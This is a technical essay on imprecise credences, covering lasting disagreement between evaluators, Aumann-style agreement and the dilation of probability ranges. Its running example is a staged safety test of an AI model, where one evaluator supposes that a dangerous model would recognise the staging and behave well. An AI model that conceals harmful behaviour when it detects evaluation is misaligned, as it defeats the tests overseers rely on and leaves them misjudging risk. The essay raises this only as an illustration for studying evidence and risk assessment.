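# Persistent disagreement among risk evaluators with imprecise credences

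## Risk ranges, shared priors and the question of lasting disagreement

A credence is a degree of belief. Orthodox Bayesian theory, the standard account of rational belief under uncertainty, represents a person's credences by a single probability function, which gives an exact number for every proposition she considers. The theory of imprecise probability instead uses a set of probability functions. If the functions in the set give a risk different values, her credence is imprecise, and she reports a range, such as 2% to 10%. Statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers work with such models.

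Evaluators who can report risks as ranges can also disagree about those ranges. The question is whether two people who start from the same set of probability functions, learn from evidence and make no mistakes can end with different ranges for the same risk, and whether the difference can last. For one simple arrangement, a two-line proof shows that the answer is no. Most of the interesting cases fall outside that arrangement.

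### Why give a risk a range

One objection to single-number credences is that they are too precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of how confident someone should be that the planet's average surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. A credence of 0.75 may be reasonable, but it is hard to see what would favour it over 0.75001 or 0.7497.

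Scarce evidence causes a different problem. A single probability function will typically give heads 1/2 both for a coin that everyone knows to be fair, and that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and for a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. The first figure is supported by a lot of evidence, the second only by symmetry. The philosopher James M. Joyce argues that this difference between the two opinions is worth representing. A set of functions can represent it, because all the functions in the set give heads 1/2 for the fair coin, while their values for the other coin range from 0 to 1.

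Evidence can also be solid and still not specific. Suppose an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in some unknown proportion. The probability of drawing blue lies somewhere from 0 to 2/3, and nothing anyone knows about the urn picks out a point in between. A risk assessor meets the same structure when she knows how often each of two safeguards fails but not whether they tend to fail together. Say each fails 10% of the time. If the failures never coincide, the probability that both fail is 0; if they always coincide, it is 10%. Multiplying the two figures gives 1%, but that step assumes independence, and she has no evidence for independence. (Haenni and colleagues, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, motivate imprecise probabilities with bounds of exactly this sort.)

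Evidence can also be vague, as when someone says that a coin's bias is "about" 2/3, or conflicting, as when one witness swears that the coin favours heads and an equally reliable one swears that it favours tails.

An evaluator who gives a range can still be clear about what she believes. Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended sets of probabilities from the 1970s on, held that a refusal to name a number can come from a "very clear and cool judgement" about the evidence (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). He distinguished this from the case of someone who has an exact credence but cannot introspect or report it exactly. Only the first case matters for what follows, because someone in the second has a single prior, and the older single-prior theory covers her.

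In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga quotes Joyce's view that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence" and argues against it using a pair of bets on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse, so anyone who takes both gains 5 for certain. Yet for someone whose probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet ranges from −10 to 15, and she may apparently refuse both. Critics pointed out that some decision rules for imprecise credences forbid refusing both, and Elga conceded this in an erratum.

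Defenders of single numbers also reply that scarce evidence is reflected in how far the number would move after the next toss, which is a lot for the untested coin and hardly at all for the fair one. That is true, but it does not by itself explain why anyone would rather bet on the fair coin. The dispute is still open, but the question about disagreement arises as long as ranges are sometimes permissible, even if they are never obligatory.

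### Sets of priors, bounds and full conditioning

An evaluator's set of priors consists of the probability functions she starts from. Each member assigns probabilities jointly to the hypothesis (for instance, that some system will cause a certain harm) and the possible evidence. It therefore fixes how probable the harm is, and how probable any given finding would be if the harm were coming and if it were not. The lowest probability that any member gives the hypothesis is its lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. These two numbers are the bounds, and the interval between them is the range.

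When evidence E arrives, Bayes' rule changes a single function p as follows. The new probability of a hypothesis H is

p(H | E) = p(H and E) / p(E).

Full conditioning updates each member of the set by this rule, discarding only those that gave E probability zero, because the ratio is undefined for them.

For example, an evaluator might have three priors, which put the probability of a harm at 5%, 10% and 20%. Under all three, a test comes back positive in 80% of the cases where the harm will occur and in 20% of the cases where it will not.

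| Prior probability of harm | Probability of a positive | Harm after a positive | Harm after a negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 23% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 26% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% | 5.9% |

In the first row, the probability of "harm and a positive" is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the probability of "no harm and a positive" is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. The total probability of a positive is 0.23, so the probability of harm after a positive is 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%. A positive widens her range from 5–20% to 17–50%, while a negative narrows it to 1.3–5.9%. This pattern is unremarkable. In stranger cases, known as dilation, every possible result would give a wider range that contains the old one.

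The range omits much of what the set contains. In the urn, blue and yellow each have the range 0 to 2/3, but every function in the set makes their probabilities add up to 2/3, which can't be inferred from the two ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes that the bounds summarize an opinion and are not the opinion itself. Two evaluators can therefore have the same range for a risk but different sets of priors.

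### Partitions and common knowledge

To compare two evaluators, we need to describe what each could learn. A partition is a list of mutually exclusive findings, exactly one of which an evaluator will learn. For someone who will see the result of a test, "positive" and "negative" form a partition. A colleague who will also see which of two laboratories ran the test has a finer partition, with four entries.

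Common knowledge requires much more than everyone knowing a fact. Two people have common knowledge of a fact if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gives the example of two people who are both present when an event happens and see each other there, which makes the event common knowledge between them. If each had instead watched it on a hidden camera, both would know that it happened, but neither would know that the other knew.

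The difference can be subtle even in a simple case. In an example from Aumann, the world is in one of four equally probable states, numbered 1 to 4. The first person learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. The second learns only whether it is 4. Both are interested in the event "1 or 4", and the true state is 1.

The first person has learned "1 or 2" and gives the event probability 1/2. The second has learned "not 4" and gives it 1/3. Each also knows the other's number, because the first can work out that the second must have learned "not 4", and the second can work out that the first would give 1/2 in every state. But the second cannot rule out state 3, where the first would have learned "3 or 4" and would not know whether the second's number was 1/3 or 1. So the second does not know that the first knows the second's number. The two numbers differ and both people know them, but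 they are not common knowledge.

If the two told each other what they had learned, they would agree immediately, because both would know that the state is 1 or 2 and would say 1/2.

### The basic result

That last observation holds for sets of priors too. *If two evaluators have the same set of priors and the same total evidence, and both use full conditioning, then they have the same range for every hypothesis.*

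Proof. Let P be the set of priors and E the total evidence. Each evaluator ends with the set of functions p(· | E) for every p in P with p(E) > 0. Since P and E are the same for both evaluators, their final sets are identical and have the same lowest and highest value for any hypothesis.

The evaluators need no common knowledge for this, and they need not even know of each other. The result is also trivial. According to a review on the forum LessWrong of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), a paper on people who exchange probabilities, pooling all the information "trivially" produces agreement.

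The earlier assumption that everyone shares a single prior is more contentious. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann observes that this amounts to assuming a common prior. Aumann thought his own theorem might even count against the assumption, since some people respect each other's opinions and still "disagree heartily", though he added that they may suspect each other of systematic errors. The basic result holds even if Harsanyi was wrong, because it applies to people who have a common set of priors, whether or not rationality requires one.

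### Where a lasting difference can come from

Suppose, then, that two careful evaluators began with the same range for a risk and still differ after everything has come in. Mistakes aside, at least one of these must hold:

- They do not have all the same evidence.
- They update by different rules.
- They turn a range into a verdict by different rules.
- They share priors over the risk but not over how the evidence bears on it.

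People easily overlook unshared evidence because they often feel that exchanging conclusions means they have exchanged reasons. In another of Aumann's illustrations, two people regard every bias of a coin as equally likely, and each watches some tosses in private. One then assigns heads on the next toss a probability of 2/3, and the other assigns it 1/3. The 2/3 could come from a single toss that landed heads or from four tosses with three heads, and the listener cannot tell which. If the first person saw three heads in four tosses and the second saw one head in four, the pooled evidence is balanced and supports 1/2. If the second saw just a single tail, the pooled evidence is three heads in five and supports 4/7. Aumann's theorem and its successors concern how far people can make up for this by repeatedly exchanging probabilities.

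One line of the table above is enough to show how updating rules can differ. After a positive result, full conditioning gives a range of 17–50%. An evaluator who instead kept only the priors that had assigned the highest probability to a positive result would be left with the 20% prior and would report exactly 50%.

Unlike the other items on the list, rules for verdicts produce no difference in ranges. Suppose two evaluators both have the range 17–50% and both think a project should stop if the risk is above 40%. One applies the limit to the upper bound and stops the project, while the other applies it to the midpoint, about 34%, and lets the project continue. Someone who hears only the verdicts will probably conclude, wrongly, that the evaluators disagree about the risk.

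The last of the four, priors over how the evidence bears on the risk, is the least obvious and the hardest to detect from outside. Suppose two evaluators both assign a probability of exactly 10% to a new AI model causing some specified serious harm, and both expect a certain test to come back positive half the time. In the test, staff stage a situation in which the model could do something harmful, and a positive means that it did. The first evaluator thinks a dangerous model will usually do the harmful thing in the test. The second thinks a dangerous model would usually detect the staging and behave well, so that most positives come from models too clumsy to do real damage.

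Their priors are easiest to compare as counts. Out of 1,000 imaginary models like this one, each evaluator expects the following:

| | Harmful, positive | Harmful, negative | Harmless, positive | Harmless, negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First evaluator | 90 | 10 | 410 | 490 |
| Second evaluator | 10 | 90 | 490 | 410 |

Each row has 100 harmful models and 500 positives, so the two evaluators agree about the risk and about the chance of a positive. If the test comes back positive, the risk rises to 18% for the first evaluator, because 90 of the 500 positives are harmful, and falls to 2% for the second, because only 10 are. A negative result would swap the two figures.

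Neither evaluator has broken a rule, since both saw the same test outcome and conditioned on it in the same way. The basic result does not apply to them because it requires a shared joint prior over the harm and the test, and their priors match only for each taken separately. Comparing their opening estimates would therefore not have revealed the difference.

Repeating the test widens the disagreement. If both evaluators treat the results as independent given whether the model is harmful, a second positive result moves the first evaluator to about 30% and the second evaluator to about 0.4%. Evidence about the test itself might bring their estimates closer together, such as its results on models that people have found to be dangerous or safe by other means.

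The evaluators in this example have single priors, but the same thing can happen with sets of priors. Both evaluators could start with a risk of exactly 10%, and after a positive result the first evaluator's set could give a risk of 14–18% and the second's a risk of 2–6%.

Roger White's coin puzzle is a purer version of the same situation. Someone takes a proposition X and writes either X or not-X, whichever is true, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. They paint over the coin so nobody can see which side is heads, then toss it, and it lands with X facing up. Everybody gave heads a probability of 1/2 before the toss. But a person who was confident of X now has reason to be confident of heads, and a person who doubted X has reason to expect tails. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people with different opinions of X would then disagree about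 heads, although none of them had been unreasonable.

### A range that stays wide and ranges that stay apart

A single evaluator might be unable to decide between the two readings of the AI test and so keep both priors in her set. She starts at 10%, and after the test her range is 2–18%, whatever the result. The arithmetic is the same as for the two evaluators, but she disagrees with nobody. A colleague with the same set and the same test result would have the same range, and by the basic result she and the colleague would continue to agree whatever further evidence they shared.

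Indecision within one person is different from disagreement between people. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Levi encouraged people to think of an undecided individual as a kind of committee whose members can disagree. The comparison is helpful, but it makes a disagreement between two people a conflict between two committees, rather than within one.

In an extreme case, an evaluator's priors for a hypothesis run from 0 to 1. Evidence that could occur whether or not the hypothesis is true will not move her bounds, since a prior of 0 stays at 0, a prior of 1 stays at 1, and the priors in between still fill the range. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes such agents as "stuck in a state of ambivalence". That is a serious problem for her, but two evaluators stuck in this way will always have the same range. Conversely, evaluators at 1–2% and 8–9% both have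 narrow ranges but disagree completely.

The width of a range is also not a reliable sign of how much evidence lies behind it. The statistician Peter Walley tentatively suggested measuring the amount of evidence by the gap between the bounds, but the two contradictory witnesses are a counterexample, since the second witness adds evidence and may well widen the range. A range can also be narrow when there is little evidence, as when it rests only on the symmetry of a fair coin.

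Similar confusions turn up in the technical literature. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, collect passages from two decades of papers that present dilation as the opposite of the merging of opinions, in which growing shared evidence brings different probability functions closer together. They object that dilation concerns the spread of values for one event, whereas the merging theorems concern the greatest difference over all events, and that a set that dilates in the short run can merge in the long run. They also treat the spread within one person's set as analogous to polarisation between people, which is more careful than equating them.

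The following sections cover both problems and all four sources of difference, starting with dilation. *Agreeing to Disagree and Dilation* (Zhang, Liu and Seidenfeld, 2017) links this apparently single-evaluator problem to disagreement between people who share a set of priors. The discussion of the agreement theorems and the section on different bounds then deal with evidence that evaluators do not fully share, followed by rules for updating and for verdicts. Disagreement over how evidence bears on a risk is discussed in connection with what more shared evidence can do, and again with the assessment of AI models.

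## How evidence can widen the range whatever it shows

The undecided evaluator put the risk at exactly 10% before the AI test and at 2–18% after it. Either result would lead to the same range, so she could have predicted this widening, called dilation, before anyone ran the test.

To define it formally, write L(H) and U(H) for the lower and upper probability of a hypothesis H, and L(H | E) and U(H | E) for the bounds after full conditioning on a finding E. A partition dilates H if, for every finding E in the partition,

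L(H | E) < L(H) ≤ U(H) < U(H | E).

The new range must extend beyond the old one at both ends, whatever the finding. Every finding must also have a lower probability above zero, so that Bayes' rule applies to every prior. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) made the first systematic study of the effect in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. They call the version defined here "strict dilation" and use "dilation" for a looser one, in which a bound may also stay where it was.

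No partition can give a range strictly inside the old one for every finding. Suppose the lower bound is 10% and every finding would raise it to at least 12%. Then every prior gives the hypothesis at least 12% after each finding. But a prior's initial probability for the hypothesis is the average of its later probabilities, weighted by the probability it gives to each finding. So every prior must have started at 12% or more, which contradicts the lower bound of 10%. The same averaging doesn't rule out dilation, because different priors can set the lower bound after different findings.

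### The test example in full

In the test example, every prior assigns a probability of 10% to harm and 50% to a positive test. The priors differ only in d, which ranges from −8 to +8 percentage points. The probability of harm is 10% + d after a positive test and 10% − d after a negative test. Multiplying each by 50%, the probability of that test result, gives the joint probabilities in the top row, and subtracting those from the column totals gives the row below.

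| | Positive | Negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | 5% + d/2 | 5% − d/2 | 10% |
| No harm | 45% − d/2 | 45% + d/2 | 90% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The number d appears in all four cells and in none of the totals. It measures the link between the test and the harm, as three of the priors illustrate:

| d | Positives among harmful models | Positives among harmless models | Harm after a positive | Harm after a negative |
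| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +8 | 90% | 46% | 18% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| −8 | 10% | 54% | 2% | 18% |

The two evaluators in the previous section, who disagreed about whether dangerous models would detect the staging, hold the priors with d at +8 and −8. With d at 0, the test is uninformative.

Before the test, each prior's probability of harm is the average over the two results:

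½ × (10% + d) + ½ × (10% − d) = 10%.

The d's cancel, so the evaluator's uncertainty about the link doesn't affect her opening estimate. Once a result arrives, only one of the two terms remains, and its d no longer cancels. After a positive result the risk is 10% + d, and since d can be anything from −8 to +8 percentage points, the range is 2–18%. After a negative result the risk is 10% − d, which gives the same range. The prior with d = −8 gives the lower bound after a positive result and the upper bound after a negative one.

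So the test doesn't create any imprecision. If someone had asked the evaluator beforehand how likely harm was *given a positive result*, she would have answered 2–18%, and she would have given the same range for a negative one. Her set of priors implied those ranges from the start, but her overall range for harm before the test didn't show them.

Her uncertainty about the direction of the link matters. Suppose she were sure that dangerous models are at least as likely to test positive as safe ones, so d could not be negative. Her range would then be 10–18% after a positive and 2–10% after a negative. Both ranges are wider than her initial exact 10%, but 10% is an endpoint of each, so this is dilation only in the looser sense. If d ran from +2 to +8, the ranges would be 12–18% and 2–8%. Neither would contain 10%, so she would learn something definite from the test despite being unsure how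 good it is.

The limits of ±8 depend on knowing something about how often dangerous models test positive. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* begins with the general rule that if two events have probabilities a and b, the probability that both happen can lie anywhere from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b. If the probability of harm is 10% and the probability of a positive test is 50%, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0 to 10%. An evaluator who knew only those two totals would dilate from 10% to 0–20%. To get 2–18%, she has to know that between 10% and 90% of dangerous models test positive.

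Pedersen and Wheeler take an example from Walley that applies the same calculation to a coin. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. Each toss has probability 1/2 of heads, but "heads both times" can have any probability from 0 to 1/2. Anyone who learns the second result, whether heads or tails, must divide by its probability of 1/2, so the probability that the first toss landed heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

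### A fair coin and a proposition of unknown probability

In that example someone may have tampered with the tosses. The best-known dilation puzzle involves no tampering. Take a fair coin and a proposition X that has nothing to do with the coin and about which the evaluator knows nothing. Her priors give X every probability b between 0 and 1. All of them give heads 1/2, and all of them treat the coin and X as independent:

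| | X true | X false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | b/2 | (1 − b)/2 |
| Tails | b/2 | (1 − b)/2 |

Now somebody who knows both facts announces whether they "match". They match if the coin landed heads and X is true, or if it landed tails and X is false. The probability of a match is b/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2, whatever b is. If the announcement is "match", then

p(heads | match) = (b/2) / (1/2) = b,

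and if it is "no match", the probability of heads is 1 − b. Since b can be anything between 0 and 1, either announcement takes the evaluator's credence in heads from exactly 1/2 to everything between 0 and 1. White's painted coin, from the previous section, has the same structure, because a coin that lands with X facing up has landed heads exactly if X is true.

Her opinion of X does not change. The probability of X given a match is (b/2) / (1/2) = b, and it is also b given no match. Because a match links heads to X, her probability for heads must now equal her probability for X. Every prior gave X some definite probability b, and the announcement is no evidence for or against X, so the probability of heads has to move to b. Many people find this backwards, because she knew the chance of heads and knew nothing about X, yet the announcement made her opinion of the coin less precise without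 improving her opinion of X.

The coin is independent of X in every prior, so learning about X alone wouldn't change her estimate for heads. But she learned that the coin and X match, and heads is independent of a match only in the prior with b = 1/2. A match favours heads if b is above 1/2 and tails if b is below 1/2. As with d, the unknown b averages out of the opening estimate but stays in the later one.

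Under full conditioning, heads can stay at 1/2 after a match is announced only if b is 1/2 in every prior, so X can't have a range. Pedersen and Wheeler nevertheless argue that a modeller may declare the announcement irrelevant to the coin. They build one set of joint probabilities on that assumption and use a different construction for the probability of a match given heads. This is consistent, but it means giving up a single set of priors updated by Bayes' rule, and whether dilation is bad enough to justify that is a separate question.

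### What dilation requires of the set of priors

In both examples some priors link the finding and the hypothesis positively and others link them negatively. Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved general versions of this, for which Pedersen and Wheeler give short proofs. The results use a simple measure of dependence. For a prior p, let

S = p(H and E) / (p(H) × p(E)).

This equals p(H | E) / p(H), so S is the factor by which the finding multiplies the probability of the hypothesis. The hypothesis and the finding are independent in that prior if S is 1, positively correlated if S is above 1, and negatively correlated if S is below 1. In the test example, S after a positive result is (10 + d)/10, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.8.

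A partition dilates H only if, for each finding E, every prior that gives H its lowest probability after E has S below 1, and every prior that gives H its highest probability after E has S above 1. A prior at the new lower bound gives H a probability below the old lower bound. It can't have started there, so E must have lowered its probability for H, which means S is below 1. The same argument in reverse applies to the upper bound.

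A second necessary condition applies to convex sets, which contain every weighted average of their members. If a convex set dilates, then for each finding it includes at least one prior in which the finding and the hypothesis are exactly independent (S equals 1). This is because S passes through 1 as a mixture shifts gradually from a prior with S below 1 to one with S above 1. A set containing only the two priors with d at +8 and −8 isn't convex, and it would still dilate from 10% to 2% or 18% although neither prior has S equal to 1. Their half-and-half mixture, the prior with d at 0, does have S equal to 1.

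Seidenfeld and Wasserman call the set of probability functions with S equal to 1 the surface of independence. The four joint probabilities for two events add up to 1, so they correspond to a point in a tetrahedron, and the points where the events are independent form a saddle-shaped surface inside it. The priors of the test example lie on a straight line that crosses this surface at d = 0. A convex set that lies entirely on one side of the surface cannot dilate.

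Dilation is certain if each finding lowers the probability of H (S below 1) for at least one prior at the old lower bound and raises it (S above 1) for at least one prior at the old upper bound. The first prior then ends below the old range and the second ends above it. The test example meets this condition because all its priors start at 10%, which is both the lower and the upper bound, and both signs of d occur.

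When the initial estimate is exact, the partition dilates the hypothesis if and only if, for every finding, some prior has S above 1 and another has S below 1. When the initial estimate is a range, the necessary and sufficient conditions differ, because the priors at the edges of the old range may not be the ones at the edges of the new range.

If every prior in an evaluator's set makes the finding and the hypothesis independent, S is 1 for all of them and the finding cannot change her range. Pedersen and Wheeler complain that the most sensational examples of dilation rely on confusion about this, because they describe two events as independent when they are independent under only some of the priors.

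Although dilation requires possible dependence, a range that stays the same does not prove that the events are independent. In Pedersen and Wheeler's example, a fat coin lands heads with probability 0.3, tails with probability 0.3 and on its edge with probability 0.4. An announcer calls heads "black" and tails "white", and when the coin lands on its edge he picks a colour for reasons nobody knows. The range for "black" on the second of two tosses is 0.3–0.7, and it stays the same after he names the first colour, whichever it is. Yet the set contains priors on which he repeats his first colour whenever he can and others on which he avoids it, so the two announcements might be dependent.

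### A failed characterisation and its repair

Pedersen and Wheeler tried to close the gap between the necessary and the sufficient conditions. They considered priors whose probability for H after E is near the new lower or upper bound, as well as those that reach it. Their theorem was that a closed, convex set dilates if and only if, for each finding, all priors sufficiently near the new lower bound have S below 1 and all priors sufficiently near the new upper bound have S above 1.

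Half of this is right. Dilation does imply the condition. The other half is false, as Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed with a set built from just two priors and their mixtures. Relabelled as a test for a harm, and written as counts out of 24, the two priors are:

| | Harm, positive | Harm, negative | No harm, positive | No harm, negative |
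| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior p₀ | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Prior p₁ | 5 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

Before the test, p₀ gives harm a probability of 15/24, or 62.5%, and p₁ gives it 6/24, or 25%. After a positive result, p₀ gives 3/11, or 27%, and p₁ gives 5/6, or 83%. After a negative result, p₀ gives 92% and p₁ gives 6%. Mixtures of p₀ and p₁ always fall in between, so the range widens whichever result occurs.

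| | Range for harm |
| --- | --- |
| Before the test | 25–62.5% |
| After a positive | 27–83% |
| After a negative | 6–92% |

A positive result raises the lower bound from 25% to 27%, so this is not dilation, even though the condition in the theorem holds. The lowest value after a positive result comes from p₀, under which the result is strong evidence against harm, and the highest comes from p₁, under which it is strong evidence for harm. Mixtures close to p₀ or p₁ behave the same way. Dilation doesn't occur because p₀ started at the top of the old range, at 62.5%, and its fall to 27% still leaves it above the old lower bound of 25%.

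Nielsen and Stewart trace the mistake to a step in the proof that uses priors with a certain probability of H before the evidence, when it should use priors with a certain probability of H after the evidence. They also show that the same example refutes a more explicit version of the theorem, which Pedersen and Wheeler published in 2015. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) had already given a correct necessary and sufficient condition for partitions with two findings.

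Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, accepted the counterexample and repaired the theorem. The original compared each prior's new probability with that same prior's old one. The repaired version instead divides p(H | E) by the lower probability L(H) when p(H | E) is near the new lower bound, and requires the result to be below 1. Near the new upper bound, it divides by U(H) and requires the result to be above 1. The repaired theorem is true but adds little to the definition, since its first half amounts to requiring that the lowest probabilities after E be lower than L(H), which dilation requires by definition. The original was appealing because it described dilation purely in terms of correlation inside each prior, but that description is still only a necessary condition when the opening estimate is a range.

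They also reversed the counterexample, so that the evaluator learns whether the harm occurs and wants the probability that the test was positive. Her range for a positive test starts at 25–46%. It becomes 20–83% if the harm occurs and 6–89% if it doesn't. (The paper prints 1/8 for the last lower bound, but the joint probabilities give 1/18.) Learning whether the harm occurs therefore dilates her probability for the test result, although learning the test result does not dilate her probability for the harm. Because correlation is symmetric within each prior, no condition that uses correlation alone can distinguish the two directions.

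### How far a range dilates

A measure of the amount of dilation comes from Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman, whose *Divisive conditioning* (1997) continued the earlier work and examined how the amount depends on the statistical model in use. For each finding, add the distance by which the lower bound falls to the distance by which the upper bound rises, and then take the smallest of these sums over all the findings:

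extent = min over E of [ (L(H) − L(H | E)) + (U(H | E) − U(H)) ].

In the test example, the extent is 8 + 8 = 16 percentage points for either result. For the coin and the unknown proposition, it is 100 points, the largest possible value.

As Pedersen and Wheeler point out, a positive extent does not guarantee dilation, since a large outward move at one end of the range can outweigh a small inward move at the other. In Nielsen and Stewart's example, a positive result raises the lower bound by 2.3 points and the upper bound by 20.8, so the range widens by 18.6 points (calculated before rounding). After a negative result it widens by 49.3. The extent is the smaller of these, 18.6 points, although the test doesn't dilate the harm.

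Pedersen and Wheeler proposed a measure that was supposed to be zero whenever there is no dilation. It multiplies a distance by a switch that is either 0 or 1. The distance for one finding is the gap between the new lower bound and the nearest prior with S at or above 1, plus the gap between the new upper bound and the nearest prior with S at or below 1. One version uses the largest such distance over all findings. In the test example, this again comes to 16 points, because the nearest prior in both cases is the one with d at 0.

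However, the switch relies on the characterisation that turned out to be false. Nielsen and Stewart don't discuss the measure, but in their example the switch is on and the measure is about 87 points, even though the partition doesn't dilate. It is safer to check first that the inequalities in the definition hold for each finding, and to use Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman's figure only if they do.

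### Density ratio classes and contamination models

Whether a set of priors can dilate depends heavily on how it is constructed. To test how much a conclusion depends on the choice of prior, statisticians often start from one distribution and let it vary within a neighbourhood. Two common kinds of neighbourhood differ greatly in how prone they are to dilation.

A *contamination model* is a set of probability functions, each of which mixes the base with a fixed share of another function, q. With a share of 10%, the set contains every function of the form 0.9 × base + 0.1 × q, where q can be any probability function. One reason to use such a model is that you suspect the base is right in 90% of cases and could be wrong in any way in the rest.

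A *density ratio class* limits how far the relative probabilities of any two states can depart from the base. With a factor of 2, if one state is three times as probable as another in the base, it can be between 1.5 and 6 times as probable in the other members of the set.

The table compares two bases in which the probability of harm is 10% and the probability of a positive test is 50%. The test is uninformative in one (d = 0) and informative in the other (d = +8).

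| Family | Test in the base | Before | After a positive | After a negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination, 10% share | Worthless | 9–19% | 8.2–26.4% | 8.2–26.4% |
| Contamination, 10% share | Informative | 9–19% | 14.7–32.9% | 1.6–19.8% |
| Density ratio, factor 2 | Worthless | 5.3–18.2% | 5.3–18.2% | 5.3–18.2% |
| Density ratio, factor 2 | Informative | 5.3–18.2% | 9.9–30.5% | 1.0–3.9% |

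Only the top row shows dilation. Before the test, the contaminating 10% can go entirely to harm or entirely to no harm, so the range runs from 0.9 × 10% = 9% up to 9% + 10% = 19%. After a positive, the base contributes only 45%, the half of its probability that fell on positives. The contaminating 10% doesn't have to be halved, because the set includes functions q that put everything on positives. The contaminating part's maximum share therefore rises from 10% to 10/55, or about 18%, and the range widens with it. After a negative, the range widens in the same way because the set also includes functions q that put everything on negatives.

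In general, if the contaminating share is ε and the base gives a finding the probability b, the range goes from a width of ε to a width of

ε / ((1 − ε) × b + ε).

This is always larger than ε, unless the finding already had probability 1 under the base. In this example, a finding with a probability of only 1% under the base would leave a range more than 90 points wide. Dilation also requires the new range to contain the old one, and with the informative test the range moves too far for that. In this example, the model dilates whenever a result would move the base's estimate of 10% by less than one percentage point. If the test is uninformative under the base, even a tiny contaminating share produces dilation.

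Density ratio classes never dilate. The proof uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the class has factor k and the base odds of H are o, the odds of H within the class run from o/k to o × k. Bayes' rule removes the states that a finding excludes and rescales the probabilities of all the others by the same amount, so the ratios between them do not change. The updated set is therefore a density ratio class with the same factor k around the updated base. If the new base odds are n, the new range is n/k to n × k. Dilation would require n/k to be smaller than o/k and n × k to be larger than o × k, so n would have to be both smaller and larger than o, which is impossible.

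A finding therefore multiplies both ends of the range of odds by the same number, so the upper end stays k² times the lower. The range may still widen in percentage points, as in the last row of the table, where it grows from about 13 points to about 21 after a positive result. But it also shifts, and the new range never surrounds the old one. Contamination models lack this property because they limit the *amount* of probability that can be assigned arbitrarily, and that amount is larger relative to what remains of the base after a finding eliminates part of it.

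Seidenfeld and Wasserman also worked out which neighbourhoods of a uniform distribution are immune to dilation. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, consider whether one could avoid the problem by accepting only sets of priors that cannot dilate. Density ratio classes illustrate what such a restriction could rule out. A class with a factor above 1 gives a range of probabilities to every hypothesis whose probability under the base distribution is neither 0 nor 1, so an evaluator who uses one can't put the risk at exactly 10% while being unsure how the test bears on it. Only a class with a factor of 1 gives exactly 10%, and it contains only the base distribution, which has a single fixed value of d.

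## Whether a rational evaluator should accept dilation

Suppose one evaluator in the test example has seen the result and reports 2–18%, while a colleague with the same priors has not seen it and still reports 10%. If dilation is a mistake, then any disagreement that depends on it is also a mistake, and the first evaluator should go back to 10%.

Pedersen and Wheeler divide critics of dilation into conservatives, who blame the ranges and want everyone to use exact probabilities, and progressives, who accept ranges but want evaluators to be selective about which evidence they update on. An evaluator who reports a range such as 2–18% needs to answer both objections.

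### White's argument

Roger White's *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), the source of the painted coin, uses dilation as a reason to reject imprecise credences altogether. One part of the case concerns what the evaluator can foresee. Applied to the test example, it goes like this:

1. The evaluator knows today that her range for harm will be 2–18% tomorrow, whatever the test shows.
2. She will get there by learning something and updating rationally. She won't have forgotten anything, and nobody will have drugged or deceived her.
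3. Anyone who knows what opinion she will rationally hold tomorrow, when she has more evidence, should hold that opinion today.
4. So her range should already be 2–18%.

But all her priors put the risk at 10%, so her range today is the single value 10%. The result is harder to accept for the coin because, by the same steps, she should have a credence range of 0 to 1 in heads before the toss, even though she knows the coin is fair.

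The third step is a version of Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, and it is hard to dismiss. If you are certain that you'll look at the timetable in an hour and rightly conclude that you have missed the last train, it is unreasonable to be hopeful now.

White also gives a version that does not mention the future. Before the toss, the evaluator's credence in the unknown proposition X is the whole range from 0 to 1, and her credence in heads is exactly 1/2. The coin lands with X facing up. She seems to learn nothing from this about either X or heads, so both credences should stay where they were. But she now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, so the two credences have to be equal, which they cannot be if neither has changed.

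These claims can't all be true. White rejects the range of credences for X. On this view, someone with no evidence either way should give X a credence of exactly 1/2, by the principle of indifference, and the other claims are then consistent. If we condition fully instead, we reject the claim that the credence in heads stays at 1/2.

### Equal ranges and different opinions

The foresight argument assumes that an evaluator who knows tomorrow's range also knows tomorrow's opinion. But the range only summarizes her set of credences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this matters for dilation. Her range is the same after a positive or a negative result, though every prior except the one with d = 0 gives a different probability in each case.

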